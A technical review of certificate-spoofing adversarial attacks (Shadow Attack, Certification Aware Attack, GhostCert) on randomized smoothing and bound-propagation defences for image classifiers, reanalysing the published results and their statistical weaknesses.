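An ablation varies or removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Ghiasi and colleagues ran their ablations on the first image of each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using a setting that needs less computation, with 30 steps and 50 noisy copies. They also raised λ_c from 1.0 to 20. A uniform brightening of 0.05 then adds 0.15 to the sum instead of 0.0075, so the attack in the ablations is more restrained than in the main experiments.

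The search starts from random noise. On these small images, it converged within ten steps, and the attacked images looked natural after only a few. The main experiments used 300 steps to be safe.

They then varied the smoothness weight λ_tv from 0 to 0.30 in steps of 0.03 and, using the three-channel attack, the colour weight λ_s from 0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.5. For each setting they print the attacked images in a row next to the original, and they plot total variation and Dissim against their respective weights. They don't report how the certified radius changes with either weight, so we can't tell how much each gain in smoothness or colour balance weakens the certificate. They also didn't vary λ_c, so the case for including C rests on the argument about uniform shifts, not on an experiment.

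### How hard the change is to notice

The only evidence that people would overlook the changes is the images printed in the paper. Nine CIFAR-10 images, shown with both versions of the attack, were selected at random, but the paper describes its ImageNet images as "some of our successful examples". It concludes that its perturbations are often less perceptible than those of ordinary norm-bounded attacks, but it includes no study with human viewers (other researchers ran one in 2026). Total variation, C and Dissim cannot replace such a study, because the attack itself minimizes them and nobody had checked whether they match what people see.

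Printed examples can mislead readers about how noticeable an attack is. Fazlija and colleagues tested six unrestricted attacks on 346 viewers, who had first passed a colour-blindness test and shown that they could spot edited photographs. Each viewer rated 50 real and 50 attacked images, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Viewers doubted even the real images, which averaged only 0.92 in one of the experiments, so an attack passed if its images scored within 0.2 of the real ones on average.

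None of the six attacks passed the test. They included the colour shifts of Hosseini and Poovendran, who had described their images as smooth and natural-looking without running any such test. The Shadow Attack was not among the six, and its grey, gradual changes may be harder to spot than a change of hue. Ghiasi and colleagues' first aim was for the attacked image to look like its original, but viewers in the *SCOOTER* study did not compare the two. A uniform brightening that is obvious next to the original might therefore well have passed, while a faint blotch on a clear sky might have failed.

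## What did the attack achieve against randomized smoothing?

The three penalties restrict how the attacked image may look, and the spoofing loss steers it towards a certificate. In randomized smoothing, the certificate depends only on how the base classifier labels noisy copies of the image. If it labels nearly all of them B, the smoothed classifier returns B with a large radius, so the attack has to get as many copies as possible labelled B.

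### From cross-entropy to a large radius

An attacker cannot easily optimize the vote itself. A slight change to a pixel usually changes no votes at all, so the count provides no gradient to follow. Ghiasi and colleagues instead use the probability P_B that the base network gives to B on each noisy copy, which changes smoothly. Their loss is the cross-entropy towards B, averaged over 400 copies:

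L = average of −log P_B(x + δ + noise).

A low average loss L guarantees that a large majority of the copies get the label B. If a copy gets a different label, the network assigns B a probability of at most one half on that copy, so the copy's loss is at least log 2, or about 0.693. Since L is the average over all copies, the share that get a different label is at most L / 0.693. If L is 0.069, at least 90% of the copies get the label B, which supports a radius of about 0.64 at σ = 0.5. If L is 0.0069, at least 99% do, and the radius rises to about 1.16.

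These figures assume that L is the average over all possible noise. The attack only estimates L from 400 copies, and certification draws fresh noise, so the change has to work on copies that were not used in the attack. Ghiasi and colleagues compare this to making a universal perturbation, a single change that fools a network on many different photographs.

Cohen and colleagues had already attacked their own smoothed classifiers, using 20 steps and a cross-entropy loss averaged over 1,000 noisy copies of the image. Their attack had a fixed L2 budget and pushed the image away from its correct label A, not towards a chosen wrong one. Salman and colleagues say the attack used the wrong objective and report that it had not been effective.

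The direction matters because an attack that maximizes the average loss can select an image that still gets the right label over one that doesn't. Suppose there are ten noisy copies, and the network gives the right label, A, a probability of 0.9 on nine of them and practically zero, say 10⁻¹⁰, on the tenth. A wins the vote by nine to one, but the average loss for A is 2.40, mostly because of the tenth copy. If the network gave A a probability of only 0.1 on all ten copies, A would lose every vote, but the average loss would be slightly lower, at 2.30.

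The Shadow Attack minimizes the loss for B, which reverses the preference. Nine copies at 0.9 and one at 10⁻¹⁰ give a loss of 2.40, whereas ten copies at 0.6, which vote unanimously for B, give only 0.51. Salman and colleagues' remedy is to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. In this example, their loss would be 0.21 for the nine-to-one vote and 0.51 for the unanimous one, so it would favour the image with the smaller radius. Their loss is good for changing a smoothed classifier's label, but the averaged cross-entropy penalizes the last few dissenting copies more heavily, and those copies reduce the radius. Ghiasi and colleagues did not compare the two losses in their smoothing experiments.

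### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ghiasi and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers at four noise levels on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. At each level, they compared the certified radii of natural, unmodified images with those of the attacked images. The table gives the mean radius, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column is the attacked mean divided by the natural mean.

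| Data set | σ | Natural images | Attacked images | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 (0.056) | 0.22 (0.005) | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 (0.111) | 0.35 (0.062) | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 (0.234) | 0.65 (0.14) | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 (0.556) | 0.85 (0.442) | 1.1 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 (0.109) | 0.31 (0.109) | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 (0.217) | 0.38 (0.191) | 0.6 |
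| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 (0.519) | 0.64 (0.322) | 0.6 |

Ghiasi and colleagues report that the attack had a success rate of 100% with three channels and 98.5% with one, excluding abstentions. They do not break these rates down by data set or noise level.

They also do not report how far the attack moved the images, but the distance must be at least the sum of the two radii if the classifier labelled the originals correctly. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, that sum averages 1.12. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, would shift each value by about five brightness steps out of 255.

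### Are spoofed radii larger than natural ones?

Ghiasi and colleagues conclude from the table that, across base models and noise levels, their adversarial examples get larger radii on average than natural images do. On CIFAR-10 this is true at all four noise levels. At σ = 0.5 the attacked images' radii also vary less than those of the natural images, which limits how many can fall far below their mean. By Cantelli's inequality, at most s² / (s² + t²) of values lie t or more below the mean, where s is the standard deviation. The attacked images' radii have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so at most 38% of them can be 0.47 or less, and at least 62% must be larger than the natural images' mean of 0.47.

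The ImageNet results do not support the summary. At σ = 0.25 the means are 0.31 and 0.30. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025), which re-tested the attack, reports that the original evaluation used 50 ImageNet images. If that means 50 at each noise level, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 0.02, twice the difference, so the data don't show which mean is larger. At σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 the attacked mean is nearly 40% lower than the natural one, and both gaps exceed four standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance.

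The choice of target labels may explain part of the shortfall. The CIFAR-10 attack tried every wrong label, but the ImageNet attack tried only ten arbitrary ones, which may not have included any that the classifier easily confuses with the right label. In one printed example, a black swan is certified as a hook. A bird of similar shape might have been an easier target and supported a larger radius, but we can't tell from this experiment.

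Even these smaller certificates could be useful to an attacker. At σ = 1.0, the average spoofed radius of 0.64 is less than one standard deviation below the mean for natural images, so such a certificate would not look unusual. A user who required a larger radius would also reject many natural images.

The comparison favours the attack in two ways, on CIFAR-10 as well. First, the attack optimizes an image for each of several wrong labels and keeps the best result, while a natural image is not optimized and has only one version to certify. The best result is judged by the whole objective, not by the radius alone. If the nine results for an image were independent draws from a normal distribution, the best would lie about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. This selection is legitimate if the attacker will accept any wrong label, but the table does not show how large a certificate an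 attacker could expect for a label fixed in advance.

The other feature is the choice of images. Ghiasi and colleagues mention leaving out images on which the classifier abstains, but not images that it already mislabels. A mislabelled image has a certified wrong label before the attack begins, which makes success easy. It also tends to have a smaller radius, which would lower the mean radius for natural images. Such images may be common at high noise. At σ = 1.0, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labelled only 44% of photographs correctly, although the other 56% include abstentions. Vo and colleagues avoided this problem by starting only from images that the classifier labelled correctly.

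### Adversarially trained smoothing

Salman and colleagues had trained stronger smoothed classifiers. For each training image, they searched for a slightly altered version that the smoothed classifier was likely to mislabel, then trained the base network on noisy copies of that version with the correct label. On CIFAR-10, this raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58%. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked the released models at σ = 0.5. To save computation, they used 40% of the images from their main CIFAR-10 experiment.

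| Classifier (CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5) | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 0.47 (0.234) | 0.65 (0.14) |
| Adversarially trained smoothing | 0.60 (0.34) | 0.65 (0.16) |

The better training raised the natural mean by 0.13 but did not change the attacked mean. This would be expected if the training makes the classifier's labels more stable in general, because that stability also helps an attacker who has moved an image well into the region of a wrong label. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that adversarial training makes the classifier too invariant, so that its label stays the same even when a change to the image should alter it.

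Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that these certificates are still open to attack, and the figures support this. The figures are weaker evidence that the attacked images do better than natural ones. With standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.16, and treating the two groups as independent, each group would need roughly 230 images for a gap of 0.05 to be two standard errors from zero. They do not report how many images made up the 40%, or the attack's success rate against this defence.

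### How many noisy copies did the certificates rest on?

The main table's entry for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12 looks odd. The attacked images have a mean certified radius of 0.22 with a standard deviation of only 0.005, so nearly all of them got the same certificate. The standard deviation for natural images at this noise level is about eleven times as large.

The sampling ceiling, the largest radius that a unanimous vote can support, would explain this. With σ = 0.12 and the usual α of 0.001, the ceiling is 0.18 for 100 copies, 0.22 for 200, 0.25 for 400 and 0.46 for 100,000, so the reported mean is consistent with about 200 copies. The spread is too, since one dissenting vote out of 200 lowers the radius from 0.219 to 0.203. If nine out of ten images had unanimous votes and the rest had one dissenting vote each, the mean would be 0.22 and the standard deviation 0.005.

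Ghiasi and colleagues do not give the number of copies they used for certification, so this is an inference. A different α would change the answer, since 100 copies with α at about 0.03 have the same ceiling. Without a ceiling at this level, though, nearly every attacked image would have needed almost the same share of dissenting copies, and the attack does not aim for a particular share.

The results for natural images support the same conclusion. For natural ImageNet photographs at σ = 0.5, Ghiasi and colleagues report a mean radius of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.217. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 6% of those photographs can have had a radius of 1.5 or more. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and found that 29% of their ImageNet test photographs were correctly labelled and certified at that radius. If the two groups used comparable classifiers and photographs, Ghiasi and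 colleagues must have certified with far fewer copies. With 200 copies, no radius at this noise level could exceed 0.91.

Another clue comes from the experiment on adversarially trained smoothing, where Ghiasi and colleagues remark that many of the natural images have the maximum radius. At σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, that maximum would be 1.91. Given a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.34, at most about 6% of the images could reach it, which is too few to fit the description "many". If the maximum were 0.91, up to half of them could reach it.

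Certificates computed from few copies are still valid, because the lower confidence bound accounts for the small sample. But at σ = 0.12, the mean radius of the attacked images reflects the number of copies more than the strength of the attack. With 100,000 copies, the same images might have received radii of up to 0.46. Natural images at the ceiling would also get larger radii, so the ratio of 1.6 could rise or fall.

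On ImageNet, the attack would probably look worse if each radius were computed from 100,000 noisy copies of the image instead of 200, because the radii of natural photographs would grow more than those of attacked images. At σ = 0.5, the average spoofed radius is 0.38. For an attacked image with that radius, about 86% of the 200 copies must have received the wrong label, and the same share of 100,000 copies would give a radius of a little over 0.5. Many natural photographs would rise from 0.91, the largest radius that 200 copies allow, to 1.5 or more.

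## What did the attack achieve against bound propagation?

The size of a spoofed certificate under randomized smoothing depends partly on how many noisy copies the user runs. Bound propagation involves no sampling, and all its certificates have the same size ε, which the user fixes in advance. An attacker therefore needs an image that gets both a wrong label and a certificate of that size. Ghiasi and colleagues looked for such images on CIFAR-10, attacking networks described in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

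### Carrying a range through the network

A simple network alternates two kinds of layer. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A ReLU layer keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last linear layer produces one score per label, and the highest score wins. As Gowal and colleagues describe it, interval bound propagation replaces each number with a range of possible values and carries those ranges through the layers.

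A range has a centre μ and a half-width r. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b,

new centre = Wμ + b,  new half-width = |W| r,

where |W| means the weights without their minus signs. The half-widths only ever add up, because each input might be off in whichever direction does the most damage. A ReLU never turns a larger input into a smaller output, so the method simply applies it to both ends of the range.

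Take an "image" of two pixel values, x₁ = 0.30 and x₂ = 0.16, and let ε be 8/255, or about 0.031. The first layer computes

z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂  and  z₂ = −x₁ + 2x₂.

The centres are 0.44 and 0.02, and both half-widths are (2 + 1) × 0.031, or about 0.094. So z₁ lies between 0.346 and 0.534, and z₂ between −0.074 and 0.114. The ReLU leaves the first range alone and cuts the second to between 0 and 0.114. Call the results h₁ and h₂, and let the scores of two labels be

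A = 2h₁ + h₂  and  B = h₁ + 2h₂.

A leads by 0.42 at the image itself, but a certificate requires A to lead for every image in the range. If we bound the two scores separately, A is at least 0.692 and B is at most 0.762. These bounds are too loose to certify A, because A is lowest when h₁ is 0.346 and B is highest when h₁ is 0.534, and no single image has both values. Gowal and colleagues therefore subtract the scores before bounding them. A − B equals h₁ − h₂, which is at least 0.346 − 0.114 = 0.232. This worst-case margin is positive, so the image gets a certificate for A. With ten labels, the winner needs a positive margin over each of the other nine.

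In this small network the bound is exact, because lowering x₁ by ε and raising x₂ by ε reduces A's lead to 0.232. In larger networks it is generally not exact. If two hidden values both equal x₁, for example, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and allows the difference to vary by 2ε either way. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and for an ordinary network the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything. The method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, but it works well only on networks trained for it.

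### What CROWN-IBP adds

Gowal and colleagues train such a network by adding a term to the loss that is low when the correct label has large worst-case margins. Early in training, the ranges are so wide that this term gives little guidance, and training can fail. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues' method, CROWN-IBP, uses a tighter bound called CROWN during this phase.

CROWN works backwards from the scores. It encloses each ReLU whose input range includes zero between two straight lines, one never above it and one never below it. This gives a linear function of the pixel values that never exceeds the true margin, and in which opposite contributions from the same pixel cancel. Doing this for every layer is slow, so CROWN-IBP takes the hidden ranges from interval arithmetic and works backwards only from the final margins. Training then shifts gradually from the CROWN bound to the interval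 bound, because linear bounds alone force the weights to be too small when ε is large.

The gain over training on interval bounds throughout was modest on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, the median share of test images without a correct, certified label fell from 73.3% to 72.2% for small networks and from 73.2% to 71.2% for large ones.

Networks also adapt to the bound used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network for ε = 8/255 on interval bounds alone. With interval arithmetic, 73.3% of test images lacked a correct, certified label. The figure was 91.4% with a different method, even though that method's bounds are typically much tighter. An attacker who wants a certificate should therefore target the bound that the defence computes.

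### Turning the training loss around

Ghiasi and colleagues do this by reusing the training loss, which is the cross-entropy calculated from the worst-case margins of the correct label. During training, the optimizer lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights. The attack replaces the correct label with a wrong label B, keeps the weights fixed and lowers the loss by adjusting the image. If the loss falls below log 2, B must have a positive worst-case margin over every other label, so the image gets a certificate for B. Unlike the attack on smoothing, this one needs no noisy copies, because it can calculate the certificate's margins and their gradients directly.

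The two-pixel network shows what the optimizer has to achieve:

| Image | Pixel values | Label | Lead at the image | Worst-case lead | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30, 0.16 | A | 0.42 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Each pixel moved by 0.09 | 0.21, 0.25 | B | 0.12 | −0.07 | No |
| Each pixel moved by 0.12 | 0.18, 0.28 | B | 0.30 | 0.11 | Yes |

An ordinary attack could stop at the second row. The third row requires a slightly larger change, well above 2ε (0.063), the minimum distance between two certified images with different labels.

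Increasing B's lead with ordinary cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a certificate, because the lead at the image doesn't determine the worst case. B leads by 0.18 at both (0.24, 0.30) and (0.04, 0.11), so ordinary cross-entropy is the same for both images. In the first, both hidden values are positive and can change in ways that reduce B's lead, and the worst-case lead is −0.01. In the second, z₁ is negative and the ReLU removes most of its range, which leaves a worst-case lead of 0.02. Only the second image gets a certificate, and the training loss is lower for it, so an optimizer minimizing that loss would favor it.

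Ghiasi and colleagues also tried the attack with ordinary cross-entropy, and report errors "roughly 50% larger" on average, where an error is an attacked image that did not get a certified wrong label. The 50% must be a relative increase, since adding 50 percentage points would take most of the averages past 100%. Averaged over the four groups of networks, the attack with the training loss fails on about 59% of images. Increasing that by half gives about 89%, so the success rate would fall from about 41% to 11%. This is a rough calculation from a rounded figure, but it suggests that most of the spoofed certificates depended on attacking the bound itself.

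The penalties on visible change are much weaker here than in the attack on smoothing, with the weight on total variation falling from 0.3 to 0.000009. At that weight, the total penalty for the checkerboard of ±0.05 described earlier would be only about 0.0005 higher than for a uniform brightening with the same L2 norm, and the norm would contribute about 0.055 in both cases. Unless the code measures pixel values or total variation on a different scale, the penalties do almost nothing to make the changes smooth rather than grainy. The step size is 2,000 times as large as before, which may point to a difference in scale. Ghiasi and colleagues do not identify any of their printed images as coming from this experiment, so the evidence that the changes are hard to notice comes from the attack on smoothing.

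### Results on 34 networks

The experiment covers nine small and eight large network designs, each trained once for ε = 2/255 and once for ε = 8/255. Ghiasi and colleagues use two measures. The *robust error*, which a defender wants to be low, is the share of natural images that do not receive a correct label with a certificate. The *attack error*, which an attacker wants to be low, is the share of attacked images that do not receive a wrong label with a certificate.

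| Networks | Measure | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, small | Robust error | 52.46% | 57.55% | 60.67% |
| | Attack error | 45.90% | 53.89% | 65.74% |
| 2/255, large | Robust error | 52.52% | 53.9% | 56.05% |
| | Attack error | 46.21% | 49.77% | 51.79% |
| 8/255, small | Robust error | 71.28% | 72.15% | 73.66% |
| | Attack error | 63.43% | 66.94% | 71.02% |
| 8/255, large | Robust error | 70.79% | 71.17% | 72.29% |
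| | Attack error | 64.04% | 67.32% | 71.16% |

Ghiasi and colleagues label the middle column "mean", but the robust errors in it are identical to the medians that Zhang and colleagues published. This mislabeling doesn't change the comparison. For the small networks at 2/255, the lowest mean compatible with the published minimum, median and maximum is 55.6%, which is above the attack error of 53.89%. The gap is wider for the other three groups.

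Subtracting the attack errors from 100% gives the success rates. At 2/255, the attack obtained certified wrong labels for about 46% of images on the small networks, where 42% of natural images received correct, certified labels. On the large networks, these figures were about 50% and 46%. At 8/255, the attack succeeded for about 33% of images on both, while 28% of natural images received correct, certified labels on the small networks and 29% on the large ones.

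The pattern in these averages does not hold for every network. On at least one small network at 2/255, the attack error was 65.74%, higher than any robust error in that group, so the attack obtained fewer certificates than the correctly labelled natural images did. For the large networks at 2/255 and the small ones at 8/255, the highest attack error was below the lowest robust error, so the attack obtained more certificates than those images on every network.

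The paper's text gives a much lower success rate at 2/255 than its table. According to the text, attacked images get certificates "roughly 15%" of the time, with an attack error below 85%. In the table, the attack error at 2/255 is at most 65.74%, so the attack succeeded on at least 34% of images on every network. The paper does not explain the difference. The table is more likely to be right, because a rate of 15% at 2/255 would be hard to reconcile with 33% at 8/255, where the certificate has to cover changes four times as large.

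### Images that the networks already mislabel

These networks make many mistakes without an attack. The table below shows how often for one network in each group, the one Zhang and colleagues list as having the median robust error.

| Networks | Natural images with a wrong label | Natural images, correct and certified | Attacked images, wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, small | 46.8% | 42.5% | 46.1% |
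| 2/255, large | 40.1% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255, small | 59.2% | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255, large | 58.7% | 28.8% | 32.7% |

At 8/255, the typical network mislabels well over half of the test images. Larger networks do somewhat better. The best one that Zhang and colleagues trained for 8/255 mislabels 54%, and a similar one for 2/255 mislabels 28%, but neither is in the groups that Ghiasi and colleagues attacked. High error rates have remained a problem for certified training generally. De Palma, Urban and colleagues (2024) write that the wide gap between the best certified defences and the best empirical ones has severely limited the use of certified defences.

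As in the smoothing experiments, Ghiasi and colleagues do not say whether they excluded images that the network mislabelled before the attack. With error rates this high, the results mean something different if those images were included.

Suppose the attack was run on every image. Any natural image that already had a certified wrong label then counted as a success without any perturbation. Other images had a wrong label but no certificate, and needed only a change that reinforced the existing mistake. In three of the four groups, the share of images mislabelled from the start exceeds the attack's success rate, so all the successes could have come from such images. That is unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out. In the fourth group, the large networks at 2/255, some successes, amounting to roughly 10% of all images, must have started from a correct label.

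On the same assumption, the claim that attacked images at 8/255 "certify even more often than natural images" is also doubtful. The 28% for small networks leaves out natural images that get a certificate for a wrong label, because the robust error counts them as errors. The attack's lead is only about five percentage points, so if even one in eleven of the mislabelled natural images had a certificate, natural images would get certificates at least as often as the attack obtained certified wrong labels.

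If the attack was instead run only on correctly labelled images, it is more impressive, because it turned between a third and a half of them into certified errors. But the comparison with natural images must then also be limited to correctly labelled ones. At 8/255, the median small network labels about 41% of natural images correctly and certifies 28%, so about 68% of its correctly labelled images have certificates, roughly twice the attack's 33%. At 2/255, small networks certify 80% of their correctly labelled images, and the attack succeeds on 46%.

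The attack therefore produces many certified wrong labels under either assumption, but neither assumption supports the claim that these labels are more common than certificates on comparable natural images. Counting the natural images with certified wrong labels, and the successful attacks that began with a correct label, would show how much of the result is due to the attack.

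## How small can the perturbation be, and do stronger smoothing defences stop it?

The Shadow Attack's objective doesn't penalise the L2 norm of the perturbation, so against randomized smoothing its images may move much further than they have to. A correctly labelled image must move by at least the sum of its own certified radius and the spoofed one. Two later attacks tried to get closer to this minimum. The Certification Aware Attack searches for the smallest change that gets a wrong label certified at any radius, while GhostCert searches for a large spoofed radius within a fixed L2 limit.

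### Certificates as step lengths

An image on the boundary between two labels has a certified radius of zero, and a deployed system would probably flag it for inspection. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues therefore look for a "confident adversarial example", an image with a wrong label and a certified radius above zero. Their attack tries to find one close to the original image.

The attacker needs the network's gradients and the noise level σ. Counting votes gives no gradient, so the attack replaces the network's all-or-nothing choice of label with a smooth approximation.

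While the image keeps its original label, the Certification Aware Attack moves it in the direction that narrows the gap between the two leading labels. It makes each step slightly longer than the certified radius, whereas an ordinary attack wastes steps that end inside the certified ball and so cannot change the label. The Certification Aware Attack also stores the balls around all earlier positions and searches for the shortest step that ends outside all of them, though even that step may not change the label.

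Once the label is wrong, the attack steps straight back towards the original image by slightly less than the certified radius, so the label stays wrong. It then computes a new certificate and repeats. If the wrong label has no certificate yet, the attack takes a small step that increases that label's lead. It stays with the first wrong label it finds, so it may miss a smaller change that produces a different wrong label.

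The one-number image at −0.4, with the boundary at 0 and σ = 0.5, shows both phases. Its true radius is 0.4, but with 1,000 noisy copies CERTIFY would typically report about 0.33. A step 5% longer than the reported radius moves the image to −0.05, where A still gets the most votes but the vote is too close for a certificate. The attack then moves the image forward in small steps. The label changes to B as soon as the image passes 0, and B is certified at about 0.06. If the attack had overshot to 0.2, where the reported radius is about 0.14, it could have stepped back to 0.07. The total change is about 0.46, of which 0.4 was needed to change the label and 0.06 to make the vote clear enough for a certificate.

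### How close the attack gets

Cullen and colleagues ran their attack on smoothed classifiers and compared it with PGD and several other standard attacks. The excess in the table is the percentage by which the change exceeds the original image's certified radius. All figures except the success rate are medians over the successful attacks.

| Data set and σ | Attack | Success | L2 size | Excess | Seconds |
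|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Certification Aware | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.53 |
| | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | Certification Aware | 96% | 1.26 | 56% | 0.86 |
| | PGD | 99% | 1.46 | 77% | 2.15 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | Certification Aware | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.49 |
| | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 51.46 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Certification Aware | 52% | 1.43 | 157% | 5.21 |
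| | PGD | 91% | 3.42 | 188% | 50.49 |

On CIFAR-10, the two attacks succeed about equally often, but the Certification Aware Attack needs changes roughly 10% to 14% smaller. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, its median change would be less than one brightness step out of 255 per pixel value if it were spread evenly across a photograph.

The ImageNet sizes make the Certification Aware Attack look better than it is, though, because it fails much more often than PGD. At σ = 1.0 its median change is less than half as large as PGD's (1.43 against 3.42), but the gap is much smaller relative to the certified radius of each original image, at about 2.6 times the radius against 2.9. The attack probably succeeded mainly on images with small certified radii, which are easier to attack. A comparison image by image is fairer. In the results table, the Certification Aware Attack produced the smallest change for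 84% of successfully attacked ImageNet images at σ = 0.5 and for 63% at σ = 1.0 (the text of the paper gives the second figure as 54%).

Images changed this little can have only small certificates. An attacked image's radius cannot be larger than the distance moved minus the original's radius. An excess of 56% therefore means a spoofed radius of at most 56% of the original's, and half of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 had an excess no larger than that. The second phase reduces the radius further, because it uses up the certificate to move the image back towards the original. A system that accepted only large radii would reject many of these images, whereas the Shadow Attack is designed to get past such a system.

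Cullen and colleagues also attacked networks trained with MACER, a method that rewards large certified radii during training. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, their attack's success rate was 77% instead of 91%, and the median change rose from 0.83 to 1.09. This is weak evidence about whether better training helps, because the networks were also much deeper, with 110 layers instead of 18, and their certified radii were about ten times smaller than those in the main experiment, although MACER is supposed to enlarge them. PGD still succeeded on 95% of the images.

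Cullen and colleagues tested their attack on bound propagation in only one experiment, using a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Interval arithmetic shows only whether a prediction is certified at a chosen ε, so an attacker who wants a step length has to search for the largest ε that is still certified. They report the results only as a chart comparing their attack's success rate with PGD's. They conclude that knowing the certificate helps the attacker here too, but they had not fully explored the settings of either attack.

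### Should certificates be secret?

Cullen and colleagues recommend treating certificates as highly confidential. They advise releasing only the label, because hiding the radius alone would not stop anyone who knows σ and the vote shares from calculating it. In some of their tests, the attack still found smaller changes than competing attacks when the attacker overestimated σ by 50%, so the attacker doesn't need to know σ exactly.

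*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI, lists robustness certificates as an experimental safety measure and, directly below, lists their exploitation by attackers as a risk.

Keeping certificates secret protects less than this advice suggests. The attack as tested requires the network's gradients, and an attacker who has the network can compute the certificates. Withholding them only hinders attackers who lack the network, and they could still train a substitute and attack that. Cullen and colleagues expect that using a substitute would make the attack harder and require more resources, but they did not test it. Withholding run-time certificates also prevents users from relying on them.

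In their 2025 *Position* paper, Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate does not even measure how much effort an attack would take. This is right about computational effort, since an attacker can use the certificate to speed up the search, but the certificate still sets a minimum distance that the attack must move the image to change its label.

### GhostCert: a mask and a budget

Vo and colleagues wanted the large certificates of the Shadow Attack at a much smaller L2 distance. Their attack, GhostCert, changes only the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier. It chooses them as follows:

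1. A segmentation model divides the image into regions that follow the outlines of objects. GhostCert keeps those larger than 300 pixels and treats all uncovered pixels as one more region.
2. A saliency map gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for its influence on the classifier's decision.
3. Each region gets a score: the total saliency inside it, divided by the sum of its area and the total saliency of the image. A large region with little influence therefore scores low.
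4. The five regions with the highest scores form a mask, and the attack leaves everything outside it unchanged.

Inside the mask, GhostCert follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, averaged over noisy copies, with no penalties for roughness or colour. The published algorithm rescales the change to a fixed L2 budget after every step, which is hard to reconcile with the published step size of 0.0001. With a budget of 4, the first step would fix almost the whole pattern and later steps would barely alter it. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code to resolve this.

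In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label B in advance, and GhostCert lowers the loss for B, much as the Shadow Attack does. In an untargeted attack, GhostCert only raises the loss for the correct label A, which moves votes away from A but doesn't concentrate them on another label. If 40% of the noisy copies are classified as one wrong label and 30% as each of two others, A gets no votes, but no label has a majority, so CERTIFY abstains.

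### How far two photographs moved

The paper gives exact figures for two ImageNet photographs. The table has two rows for each photograph, one per attack, and the last column gives the minimum distance for the two radii in that row.

| Original radius | Attack | Spoofed radius | L2 distance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | GhostCert | 1.23 | 4 | 1.63 |
| 0.40 | Shadow Attack | 1.14 | 13.28 | 1.54 |
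| 0.58 | GhostCert | 1.23 | 6 | 1.81 |
| 0.58 | Shadow Attack | 1.23 | 12.94 | 1.81 |

GhostCert's change is 30% as large as the Shadow Attack's for the first photograph and 46% as large for the second. The two changes are still about 2.5 and 3.3 times the minimum, so smaller ones may exist. They are also far larger than any radius that smoothing could certify at this noise level.

The radius of 1.23 occurs three times, probably because it is the largest that could be certified. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, and at σ = 0.5 a unanimous vote then gives a radius of 1.23. They do not print σ next to these images, but the maximum at σ = 0.25 is only 0.62, and 1.23 would be unlikely to recur at σ = 1.0. If σ was 0.5, the vote was unanimous for three of the four attacked images, and the fourth, at 1.14, lost two votes out of 1,000. The figures therefore support the claim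 that GhostCert needs a smaller perturbation, but give little support to the claim that it obtains larger certificates, because with more copies the radii might have differed in either direction.

Comparing the attacks by distance also favours GhostCert, which has an L2 budget, over the Shadow Attack, which is designed to make smooth changes. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, a distance of 4 changes each value by 2.6 brightness steps, and a distance of 13.28 changes it by 8.7. But GhostCert concentrates its change within a mask. If the mask covers a quarter of the photograph, a distance of 4 averages more than five steps inside it, and neighbouring pixels can change in opposite directions.

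### One network, three networks and a denoiser

For each classifier and noise level, Vo and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs that the classifier labelled correctly and certified. They tried budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and compared GhostCert with both the original Shadow Attack and a version they limited to the same budgets.

They attacked three kinds of smoothed classifier:

- a single ResNet-50, the type of network that Cohen and colleagues had used on ImageNet;
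- an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks, which averages their scores for each noisy copy before choosing a label, and whose training rewards consistent answers under noise;
- DensePure, which uses a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise step by step, to clean each noisy copy before a large transformer network labels it.

Both the ensemble and DensePure certify more natural images correctly than a single ResNet-50 does, so they might also resist spoofing.

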